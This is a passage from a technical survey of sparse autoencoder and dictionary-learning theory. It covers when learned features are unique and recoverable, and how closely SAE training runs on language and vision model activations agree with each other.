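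In *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, Wang, Wu and Yu (2019) give an example in which the true dictionary is a local minimum of the ℓ1 cost but not the global one. They prove that, under certain conditions, it is still the only sharp local minimum, meaning that the cost rises at least in proportion to the distance from it. For example, |x| has a sharp minimum at zero but x² does not. A researcher with several candidate dictionaries can therefore perturb each one to find which is a sharp minimum, and keep that one.

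Their theorem allows all activations to be nonnegative, which is closer to an SAE. But the conditions for a sharp minimum still involve the average of sⱼ·sign(sᵢ) for each pair of features. This average is large when positive features often occur together, which is why the correlated pair above fails.

### Finding one feature at a time

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gives an efficient algorithm that provably finds a square dictionary without needing a good starting point. If the samples are the columns of a matrix X and their codes are the columns of S, then X = AS, where A is the dictionary. Each row of S contains one feature's activations across the samples. Because A is invertible, the rows of X and the rows of S have the same set of weighted sums.

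Spielman and colleagues assume that features are active independently with probability θ, and that their strengths are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Two such histories rarely overlap much, so their sum has many more nonzeros than either one. With a number of samples proportional to m log m, the true histories are the sparsest vectors among all the weighted sums. The algorithm looks for them as follows:

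1. Add two samples to get a vector r.
2. Find the weights w that minimise ‖wᵀX‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1, which is a linear program.
3. Repeat with other pairs of samples, and keep the sparsest linearly independent results.

A change of variables shows why this works. With r = Ab and z = Aᵀw, the constraint becomes bᵀz = 1 and the objective becomes ‖zᵀS‖₁. If the objective were proportional to ‖z‖₁, the minimizer z would be nonzero only at the position of b's largest entry, and the output would be one feature's history.

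For independent features, the approximation is good enough if b has at most about 1/θ nonzeros. Since b has on the order of θm nonzeros, θ²m must stay below a constant, so the average number of active features, θm, can be at most of order √m. For m = 768, √m is about 28, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. The proof also requires on the order of m² log² m samples. Spielman and colleagues show that algorithms of this style fail once the number of active features reaches the order of √(m log m). A later method by Sun and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, allows the number of active features to grow in proportion to m.

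Without independence, a simpler version of the algorithm, in which r is a single sample, can fail on the correlated pair. If r contains only the first feature, the history s₁ has an objective value of 100. The difference s₁ − s₂ also satisfies the constraint, and its value is only 72 because the two activations cancel in 64 samples. The linear program therefore returns the difference. Step 3 also ranks it ahead of the true histories, because it has 72 nonzeros and they each have 100.

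Some newer results replace the probability model with a geometric condition. *BLISS* (2026) describes conditions on how the codes are arranged that make the true square dictionary the only solution, up to the usual ambiguities, of a constrained volume-minimisation problem. The codes no longer need to be drawn independently, but an algorithm still has to find the solution.

### More atoms than dimensions

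An overcomplete A has no inverse, so the weighted sums of the rows of X no longer include every feature's history. Wu and Yu report that Arora and colleagues, and Agarwal and colleagues, developed methods for this case that cluster the samples instead. When atoms are nearly perpendicular, two samples that share an active feature tend to have a larger inner product in absolute value than two that share none. An algorithm can use these larger inner products to group the samples that contain a given feature, allowing each sample to belong to several groups. Aligning the signs of the samples in a group and then averaging them gives an estimate of that feature's atom.

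Clustering and averaging both depend on the other features varying enough to cancel or become negligible. In the example above, 64% of the samples with the first feature also contain the second. Even if an algorithm found exactly the samples with the first feature, their average would be a₁ + 0.64a₂, which is 33 degrees from a₁. If the signs were independent and random, flipping each sample to make the first activation positive would make the second feature average out. Nonnegative codes cannot cancel this way, so each other feature has to be rare within the group.

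An alternating method can start from such an estimate. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Arora and colleagues that guarantees a starting point within a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary when the coherence is low enough. This provides the starting point that the local results lack, but only for data that satisfy the initialisation's assumptions. For the ℓ1 cost in the overcomplete case, Wu and Yu cite a local guarantee by Geng and colleagues that allows k up to the order of 1/μ, compared with 1/μ² in the square case.

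### What a one-layer encoder can't do

SAEs are more restricted than these methods because their encoder must compute all activations at once, with one matrix multiplication, a bias and a simple nonlinear function. Sparse coding instead solves an optimisation problem for every sample. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the SAE approach as amortised inference, in which one learned function replaces the separate optimisations. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

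*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the amortisation gap can't be zero for all k-sparse codes when m > d and k ≥ 2, even if the dictionary satisfies the conditions under which sparse coding succeeds. To see why for nonnegative codes, suppose a latent computes max(0, w·x + c) and always returns the exact strength of feature j.

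- When only feature j is active, with strength t, the latent must return t for every t > 0. Therefore c = 0 and w·aⱼ = 1.
- When another feature i is also weakly active, the latent must still return t. Therefore w·aᵢ = 0.

So w must be perpendicular to every atom except aⱼ. In an overcomplete dictionary, the other atoms normally span the whole space, so only w = 0 is perpendicular to all of them. But this contradicts w·aⱼ = 1. With k = 1, the second step doesn't apply, so w·aᵢ only has to be zero or negative for i ≠ j.

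The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, but a rough calculation can estimate it. Suppose there are 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, 40 features are active at strength 1, and the encoder scores each feature by the inner product of x with its atom. Active features score about 1 and inactive ones about 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.23 because the atoms overlap. A threshold of 0.5 misses about one in 80 active features but lets in 58 inactive ones. If the encoder instead keeps the 40 highest scores, about 36 of them belong to active features. Learned encoder weights may do better, but variable strengths make the task harder.

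Sparse coding should work well at this size. In simulations, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that ℓ1 coding of each sample recovered the codes almost perfectly once d exceeded about 2k·ln(m/k), which is 370 for these values of m and k. The paper scored recovery by matching learned activations to the true ones and averaging the absolute correlations, so a perfect score would be 1. SAEs' scores levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, even with far more dimensions than ℓ1 coding needed.

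A poor encoder can also make the dictionary worse, because training fits the atoms to the codes the encoder produces. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* replaced an SAE's encoder with ℓ1 coding but kept its dictionary, and the results were still worse than those of a method that used ℓ1 coding while learning its own dictionary. Nelson and colleagues, by contrast, traced most of the disagreement between two SAEs to their encoders. But they compared the SAEs with each other, which doesn't rule out errors that both dictionaries share.

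O'Neill and colleagues found that encoders with more layers inferred codes more accurately on artificial data, with little extra computation. *From superposition to sparse codes* leaves open which sparse coding methods could handle tens of millions of features.

### Independent features and extreme sparsity

Independence alone doesn't guarantee that an SAE recovers the features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyses an SAE with no biases and the same atoms in its encoder and decoder. The features are independent, identically distributed and nonnegative. If the true atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true dictionary A minimises the reconstruction error, but the encoder with that dictionary returns max(0, AᵀAs), which usually differs from the true features s.

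In one of the paper's examples, the three atoms are (0, 1), (√3/2, −1/2) and (−√3/2, −1/2), at 120 degrees to each other. The true code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) gives the observation (0.17, 0.3), and the encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0). This error has two causes. First, the atoms add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from all three activations leaves the observation unchanged. The resulting code, (0.4, 0.2, 0), has fewer active features, so no method could prefer the true code on grounds of sparsity. Second, the encoder loses the second feature, which sparse coding would keep because it would find (0.4, 0.2, 0).

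Another example in the paper has only the first problem. The atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the code is (0.5, 1, 0.8). The encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0), which is also the sparsest nonnegative code. Three features are active in two dimensions, so the activations could not be recovered.

The paper proves full recovery as the probability of a feature being active goes to zero, provided no two atoms have a positive inner product. Almost every nonzero sample then has a single active feature, which the encoder returns correctly because all other scores are zero or negative. If the SAE has exactly m latents, this solution is unique up to their order.

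Both conditions are restrictive. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can have pairwise inner products of zero or less, so 768 dimensions allow at most 1,536 features. The argument that rare features produce samples with only one active feature also assumes independence. If Lyon never occurs without France, no sample has Lyon as its only active feature, however rare Lyon is.

### Training by firing frequency

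Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that an SAE training method can recover features when more than one is active at a time. The method controls how often each latent fires instead of penalising activations. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, and a separate rule periodically adjusts the biases. This rule lowers the bias of a latent that fires more often than its target frequency and raises the bias of one that almost never fires. The full version divides the latents into groups with different targets, by default from 10% down to 0.1% of inputs, so that there are suitable latents for both common and rare features.

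The theory places these conditions on the data:

- Each sample has at most a fixed number of active features, with nonnegative strengths.
- An active feature's average strength is not negligible.
- Different atoms are nearly perpendicular.
- Among the samples that contain any one feature, the share that contains any other given feature is far below 1/√m.

The last condition replaces independence with a limit on co-occurrence. A rough calculation explains the 1/√m. The average of all the samples that contain feature i is a multiple of aᵢ plus a weighted sum of up to m − 1 other atoms, each with a weight of at most ρ, the largest co-occurrence share. If the atoms are nearly perpendicular, the squared length of that weighted sum is at most about mρ², which is small if ρ is far below 1/√m.

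With 4,096 features, 1/√m is 1.6%. If three features are active per sample and all features are equally common, independent features would have a co-occurrence share of about 0.07%. The condition therefore allows some pairs to occur together several times more often than they would by chance. It excludes Lyon and France, whose share is 100%.

Chen and colleagues also prove, without assuming a probability distribution or knowing m, that the atoms are nearly unique under these conditions. Another dictionary can at most split a true atom into several that combine to give it. Like the uniqueness theorem of 2006, this result covers only alternative dictionaries that meet the same conditions as the true one.

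The recovery theorem covers a simplified version of the method, with a single group of latents and fixed biases. It assumes that the atoms are random Gaussian vectors and that the features are about equally common. It also takes the SAE's output to be vanishingly small, so that the latents do not affect one another's training. Under these conditions, for every feature, at least one latent aligns almost perfectly with that feature's atom after a fixed number of steps.

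Because the latents don't divide the features among themselves, the theorem relies on having so many that some start near each atom. The required number is about

m · (1/f)^(1/h²),

where f is the target firing frequency and h is a strength that each feature reaches reasonably often. Samples are scaled so that each code has length 1, and with three equally strong active features 1/h² is 3. For m = 384 and f = 1%, the formula gives 384 million latents. Simulations of this size used at most 3m, or about 1,150. There, the latents interacted: once one had learned a feature, the remaining error no longer drew others towards it.

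Chen and colleagues also trained SAEs on activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Their full method reconstructed the activations about as well as a TopK SAE, and its latents were more consistent across random seeds. An SAE with an ℓ1 penalty was even more consistent in three of four comparisons. But consistent latents are not necessarily correct, since every run could learn the same tilted atom, like the one in the ℓ1 example above.

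The co-occurrence limit matters in practice as well as in the proof. In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions and three features active at a time, the share of recovered features fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√m, or about 6%. Yet sparsity can still determine every atom at much higher co-occurrence, as in the six-feature example with a correlation of 0.85, where feature 2 is present in 90% of the samples that contain feature 1.

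## Do transformer activations meet the conditions?

Nobody knows the true dictionary or codes of a language model, so researchers can't check the theorems' conditions directly. They have to rely on the activations and the SAEs they train. This evidence shows that some conditions fail and that others matter less in practice than in the proofs.

### The arithmetic for a small language model

Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and 40 active features on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, using 512 million tokens (words or parts of words). At this size, some conditions reduce to arithmetic:

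| Condition | Arithmetic | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough dimensions for every code to be unique | 2k = 80 is below d = 768 | Yes |
| At least as many equations as unknowns | About 4,300 samples needed, 512 million available | Yes |
| Coherence low enough to prove uniqueness | The lowest possible coherence, 0.033, covers only k ≤ 15 | No |
| Samples from every support | About 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports | No |

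Both failures concern the proof techniques. The coherence test rejects even random dictionaries, whose 40-sparse codes are unique.

The condition that every support appear in the data also seems stricter than recovery needs. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) use Hillar and Sommer's theorem to argue that TopK SAEs should agree across runs. At the size above, the theorem's set would contain about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ codes, but their simulations succeed with far less data. In one of them, 80 features with eight active at a time have 29 billion possible supports, so 50,000 samples miss nearly all of them. An SAE with 160 latents still learned the atoms well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between the true atoms and their matched latents.

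According to a survey by Shi and colleagues, a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in k to recover every combination of k active features, whereas sparse coding needs a width of order k ln(m/k). Here k² is 1,600 and k ln(m/k) is about 185, so 768 dimensions may be enough for sparse coding but too few for a linear map. This is only a rough guide, because neither scaling rule gives its constant factor.

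The remaining conditions depend on what the activations are like. If one of them fails, more data of the same kind will not help.

### Features that are almost always on

A TopK SAE can't test whether activations are exactly k-sparse, because it sets all but k latents to zero whatever the data. How often each latent fires is more informative. With 4,096 latents and k = 40, the average latent is active on 1% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which it calls dense.

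Dense latents could be a side effect of SAE training. One experiment tested this on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B by removing the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on the remainder had very few dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense signals seem to come from the model.

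Many dense latents form pairs with nearly opposite atoms. SAE activations are usually nonnegative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a direction whose signal can be positive or negative. Some of these directions track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model always needs this information, so every activation vector may contain it.

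A feature that is active on every token would violate both the limit on k and the singleton intersection property. Every support would contain it, so any two supports that share another feature i would also share this one, and the property would fail for every other feature. Each of those features would be like Lyon, which never occurs without France. An always-active feature whose strength varies can therefore make every other atom aᵢ ambiguous, because the data can't distinguish aᵢ from aᵢ − λa₀, where a₀ is the always-active feature's atom.

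This damage is limited, because the theorems can still apply to what remains of the other atoms after projecting a₀ out of the activations. Sun and colleagues did something similar with a whole subspace, and the remainder looked much sparser. A feature active on 30% of tokens does less harm, because the other 70% have supports that don't include it.

Another group of dense latents seems to change meaning from text to text. One pair of opposite latents appeared to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along 11 such pairs and asked a language model to judge which latent each continuation resembled. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when its examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. If the meanings of these latents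 depend on context, recovering a latent's direction would not be enough to determine what it means.

### A well-conditioned dictionary

Nelson and colleagues' impossibility theorem, by which a dictionary doesn't always determine its codes, relies on badly arranged atoms. For k = 2, their construction can use the atoms

(1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5, (1, 2)/√5.

The observation (3, 3) is three times the sum of the first two atoms and √5 times the sum of the last two. If activations can be negative, either pair can reproduce every observation in the plane. For larger k, the construction puts all m atoms in a k-dimensional subspace. This dictionary is far more degenerate than one that reconstructs real activations well.

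To exclude such cases, the RIP would have to hold for every set of 2k atoms, which nobody can check. Nelson and colleagues require the RIP only for the union of any two supports that occur in the data. Their approximate RIP (aRIP) allows a set of atoms to be dependent as long as no two samples together use all of them. The aRIP resembles the weaker condition that Garfinkle and Hillar substitute for the spark condition.

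Half a billion tokens still form about 10¹⁷ pairs, so Nelson and colleagues measure a substitute. For each token, they take the 80 latents with the highest encoder scores and compute the matrix of inner products between their atoms. They then average the squared distance of its eigenvalues from 1. For 80 unit atoms, this average equals 79 times the mean squared cosine between different atoms, so random atoms in 768 dimensions would give 79/768 = 0.103.

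The TopK SAE on Pythia scored 0.183. An SAE that allows negative activations, trained with the measure as a penalty, scored 0.114. The atoms that compete to explain a token therefore overlap more than random atoms do, but on average not by much. However, the theorem requires that no linearly dependent set of 80 atoms occurs, and a low average doesn't rule one out. Such a set has one zero eigenvalue, which adds only 1/80 = 0.0125 to the measure.

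### Varied supports and freely varying strengths

Having many features does not prevent activations from meeting Nelson and colleagues' condition that, for every feature, two samples can share that feature and no other. If each token had 40 active features chosen at random from 4,096, about one pair of tokens in 15,000 would share a given feature and no other.

Strict rules between features are an obstacle, and the parent–child pairs that Peng and colleagues found in one SAE suggest that such rules are common.

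Checking this condition on an SAE's own codes can be misleading, because absorption can make them satisfy it even when the true codes don't. With absorption, the parent's latent stops firing whenever the child is active, so the child's latent fires alone. The theorem would still apply to two SAEs whose codes satisfy the condition this way, but it would guarantee only that they agree on the absorbed atoms.

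The condition that strengths fill a region of positive volume is harder to check, because with random supports almost no support would occur twice at the size above. Nelson and colleagues argue that the condition is mild. For a fixed support, the code is a linear function of the activation vector plus a constant, so the strengths usually fill a region if the activations vary in at least k dimensions.

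The condition fails when an SAE uses several latents to represent something with fewer degrees of freedom. For example, if two latents represent a position on a circle of fixed radius, their strengths lie on a curve, which has no area. The evidence on circular features below makes this kind of failure plausible, although Nelson and colleagues consider it pathological.

Nelson and colleagues found that their original version of this condition was too weak while checking their proof in the proof assistant Lean with the help of GPT-6 Astra. The original version provided k varied samples with the same support in the first SAE, but the proof also needs those samples to share a support in the second SAE. The positive-volume version fixes this.

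### A small residual

With these conditions in place, Nelson and colleagues' main theorem bounds the disagreement between two SAEs. Like Garfinkle and Hillar's, its proof matches supports first and then atoms. Let ε be the largest reconstruction error of either SAE and δ the aRIP constant. Let ζ measure how varied the codes are: it is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of a matrix of k codes with the same support. After reordering and sign changes, matching atoms differ by at most

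4√k · ε(1 + 2/α) / (ζ√(1 − δ)), where α² = 1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))².

The difference between the codes also shrinks in proportion to ε. The theorem applies only if

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)).

In the best conceivable case, δ = 0 and α = 1. For activations of unit length, ζ can then be at most 1, so for k = 40 the error must be below 0.0066. The SAEs on Pythia had average squared errors between 0.148 and 0.179, which correspond to errors of length about 0.4, roughly 60 times the limit.

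The proof guarantees only a value of ζ below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ at this size, for activations of unit length. The value is this small because of the proof technique, which allows for a rival SAE that scatters the samples over all 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports. An error of 0.4 is a separate problem, because it leaves room for a different dictionary to fit the same activations.

The findings in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) don't fit the harmless explanation that the error is random noise. In public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, a linear function of the activation vector predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Another predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector itself. Large SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones. Noise of constant size that is independent of the features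 would produce neither pattern.

Predictable errors don't rule out a sparse model, because features that the SAE hasn't learned would cause them too. The part of the error that no linear function predicts is more troubling. Engels and colleagues found that, in middle layers, this part stays roughly constant as SAEs become wider, if the number of active latents is fixed. They also found that optimising the codes separately for each activation vector reduces it only slightly. So neither missing features nor a weak encoder seems to explain most of it. It shrinks when more latents are active, which suggests that k is too small in some of these SAEs.

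### Features that need more than one dimension

The equation x = As gives each feature a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) looked in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts that don't fit this description. They wrote sets of prompts that differ mainly in one concept, such as the day of the week, and plotted the activations along their principal components. The days formed a cycle, colours formed a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness, and years and temperatures formed other smooth shapes. Moving an activation from the centre of the Wednesday examples to the centre of the Thursday examples smoothly changed the words the model predicted, so the model seems to use this geometry.

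Block-sparse theory covers a two-dimensional feature if the group of atoms is known. Otherwise, the data may still determine the feature's plane, but not the individual atoms. Suppose the data cover a circle evenly and an SAE places ten evenly spaced atoms around it, with one active at a time. The average squared error is then about 3% of the circle's squared radius. Rotating all ten atoms by the same angle doesn't change this error, so each training run can end at a different angle.

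Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways for an SAE to represent such a shape. In the simplest, which they call capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the subspace that contains the shape. In shattering, each atom covers its own stretch of the shape. Dilution falls between the two, with many overlapping latents jointly representing the shape.

They trained five types of SAE on Llama and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Averaged over concepts and SAEs, the reconstruction of a shape kept improving with more latents, well beyond the number of dimensions in its subspace, which is dilution. For the concept of years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, firing on one year in every ten, and others that responded to the decade.

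These groups also complicate the measurement of co-occurrence. Two latents may fire together because their concepts appear in the same texts or because both represent parts of one shape. Latents that cover different parts of a circle may exclude each other, even though the model has no rule that keeps separate concepts apart. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted an Ising model, which estimates a coupling for each pair of latents after accounting for how often each fires and for indirect links through other latents. In a test on nine latents for colours, days and temperatures, strong couplings grouped the latents by concept, while the cosine similarities of their atoms did not.

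The study covers a limited set of concepts, chosen because they vary continuously, so it can't establish what share of a model's features have more than one dimension. It does show that some do, and for those features no single atom is the true one.

### Better SAEs on artificial and real data

Nelson and colleagues tested how much agreement between training runs improves when SAEs match the theory more closely. They started with a TopK SAE and made three changes in turn: allowing negative activations, adding the aRIP penalty, and replacing the one-step encoder with one that refines the code in five steps. They trained each version several times and compared the runs.

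| Data | SAE | Squared error | Overlap of active sets | Similarity of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.606 |
| Artificial | + negative activations | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.935 |
| Artificial | + aRIP penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.933 |
| Artificial | + five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M | + negative activations | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
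| Pythia-160M | + aRIP penalty | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| Pythia-160M | + five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 (images) | TopK | 0.217 | 0.519 | 0.836 |
| DINOv2 (images) | + negative activations | 0.235 | 0.524 | 0.862 |
| DINOv2 (images) | + aRIP penalty | 0.237 | 0.585 | 0.846 |
| DINOv2 (images) | + five-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.807 |

On artificial data, two runs of the final version produce almost identical results. The error has a length of about 0.03, several times the theorem's best-case limit of 0.0066, so runs can agree even when errors are larger than the proof allows.

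But the artificial data avoid most of the difficulties above. Each code starts as 4,096 independent Gaussian numbers, and only the 40 largest in absolute value remain. Every support is equally likely and signs are random, so the near-perfect result doesn't test correlated features. There are no weak activations either, because the 40 largest values are nearly all above 2.5 standard deviations. A harder version draws the atoms in clusters, which makes their directions alike, but the features still occur independently. In this version, the final similarity of atoms falls to 0.932 and the overlap to 0.873.

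On real activations, the better encoder has the opposite effect. It gives the lowest error on both models but also the lowest agreement between runs. On Pythia, its overlap of 0.375 means that two runs share about 22 of their 40 active features for a typical token, compared with about 31 for the SAE that only adds negative activations.

Sparse coding each sample separately made the codes from different runs more consistent on artificial data. On Pythia and DINOv2, it made them less consistent for every version of the SAE.

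Nelson and colleagues suspect that training runs get stuck at different solutions, and that 4,096 atoms may be too few. Another possibility is that no dictionary of this kind fits the activations closely. The best SAE leaves about 15% of the squared length unexplained on Pythia, compared with 0.1% on the artificial data. If many dictionaries fit about equally well, a more flexible encoder may let each run fit the data differently.

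### Different seeds, different features

The same problem had appeared in a larger test by Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

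Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of one run's latents had no counterpart in any other run. Some of these had clear meanings, so a single run probably misses interpretable features. Agreement fell with more latents or a larger k and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses.

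Song and colleagues reply that high agreement is achievable. Their TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, also trained on Pythia-160M, had an average similarity of 0.80 after matching. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Song and colleagues averaged the similarity of the atoms, whereas Paulo and Belrose counted latents that passed a threshold for both encoder and decoder. Song and colleagues also used a narrower SAE on a different part of the network and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement.

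Agreement was much higher for common features than for rare ones. The rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51, and the most common had 0.96. A simulation by Song and colleagues suggests why. They divided 800 features into ten equal clusters, some much more common than others, and gave the SAE only 80 latents. The number of latents per cluster grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common cluster gets about 38 latents and the rarest gets one or two, although each contains 80 features.

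Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared individual latents across 96 runs on GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10%, the unstable ones, reappeared in at most 5%. With ten times as much training data, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. Unstable latents fired less often and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

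They propose that many unstable latents are different choices of atoms within the same subspace. In a 32-dimensional simulation of this, 80 of 100 features had generic directions and the other 20 had atoms in a single plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The theory predicts this difference, because any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent.

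The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable atoms occupy similar subspaces in different runs, but the effective dimension of these subspaces is 59% to 65% of that of the whole space, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap a great deal. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support this mechanism but don't prove that it explains every unstable latent.

### Why agreement between runs is not enough

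If the activations determine the dictionary and training finds it, every run must produce the same atoms, so widespread disagreement between runs means that at least one of these assumptions is false. It doesn't mean that every latent that appears in only one run is wrong, since one run may find a true feature that the others miss. Spare latents can also cause disagreement. In the simulation with 80 features and 160 latents, similarity to the true atoms was 0.95, but similarity between runs was only 0.77.

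Agreement between runs proves less than disagreement, because runs can agree on a wrong answer. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the same directions every time on the same data, but they are at right angles to each other, so they can't be the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary. SAEs can also agree on a wrong answer if their training objective favors it.

The ℓ1 penalty, which can favour tilted atoms, is a likely case. SAEs with this penalty were the most stable that Gerasimov and colleagues tested. At a similar number of active latents, 81% of latents in the ℓ1 SAEs were stable, compared with 52% in the TopK SAEs. The ℓ1 SAEs also explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89%.

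Using stability to choose k carries a similar risk. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share rose from 5% at k = 32 to 12% at k = 80. Stability therefore favours a small k, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments suggest that a small k makes latents mix correlated features. Persistence across SAE widths, which Peng and colleagues measured, has the same limitation.

Checking stability still reveals failures that other tests miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written explanations of the latents could score well, but few latents were stable across runs. Shi and colleagues cite a related result from Korznikov and colleagues, who found that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

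A latent may fail to detect a feature even if its atom points in exactly the right direction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network with known features and matched each feature to the closest atom, ignoring sign. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present. In a poorly trained one, 17 of 22 never did, including some with a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1.

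Some of these failures occur because the network stores two features in opposite directions. If the comparison ignores signs, an atom along one of them also counts as a perfect match for the other, even though its latent fires for only one. Nelson and colleagues and Song and colleagues also ignore signs when they compare atoms. The dense latents in real SAEs often come in opposite pairs. In a public SAE for GPT-2, Bal found close matches for only seven of 83 concepts, and one of those seven latents never fired for its concept. Seven cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is. To find out whether a latent stands for something the model uses, researchers have to check when it fires and what changes when they alter it.
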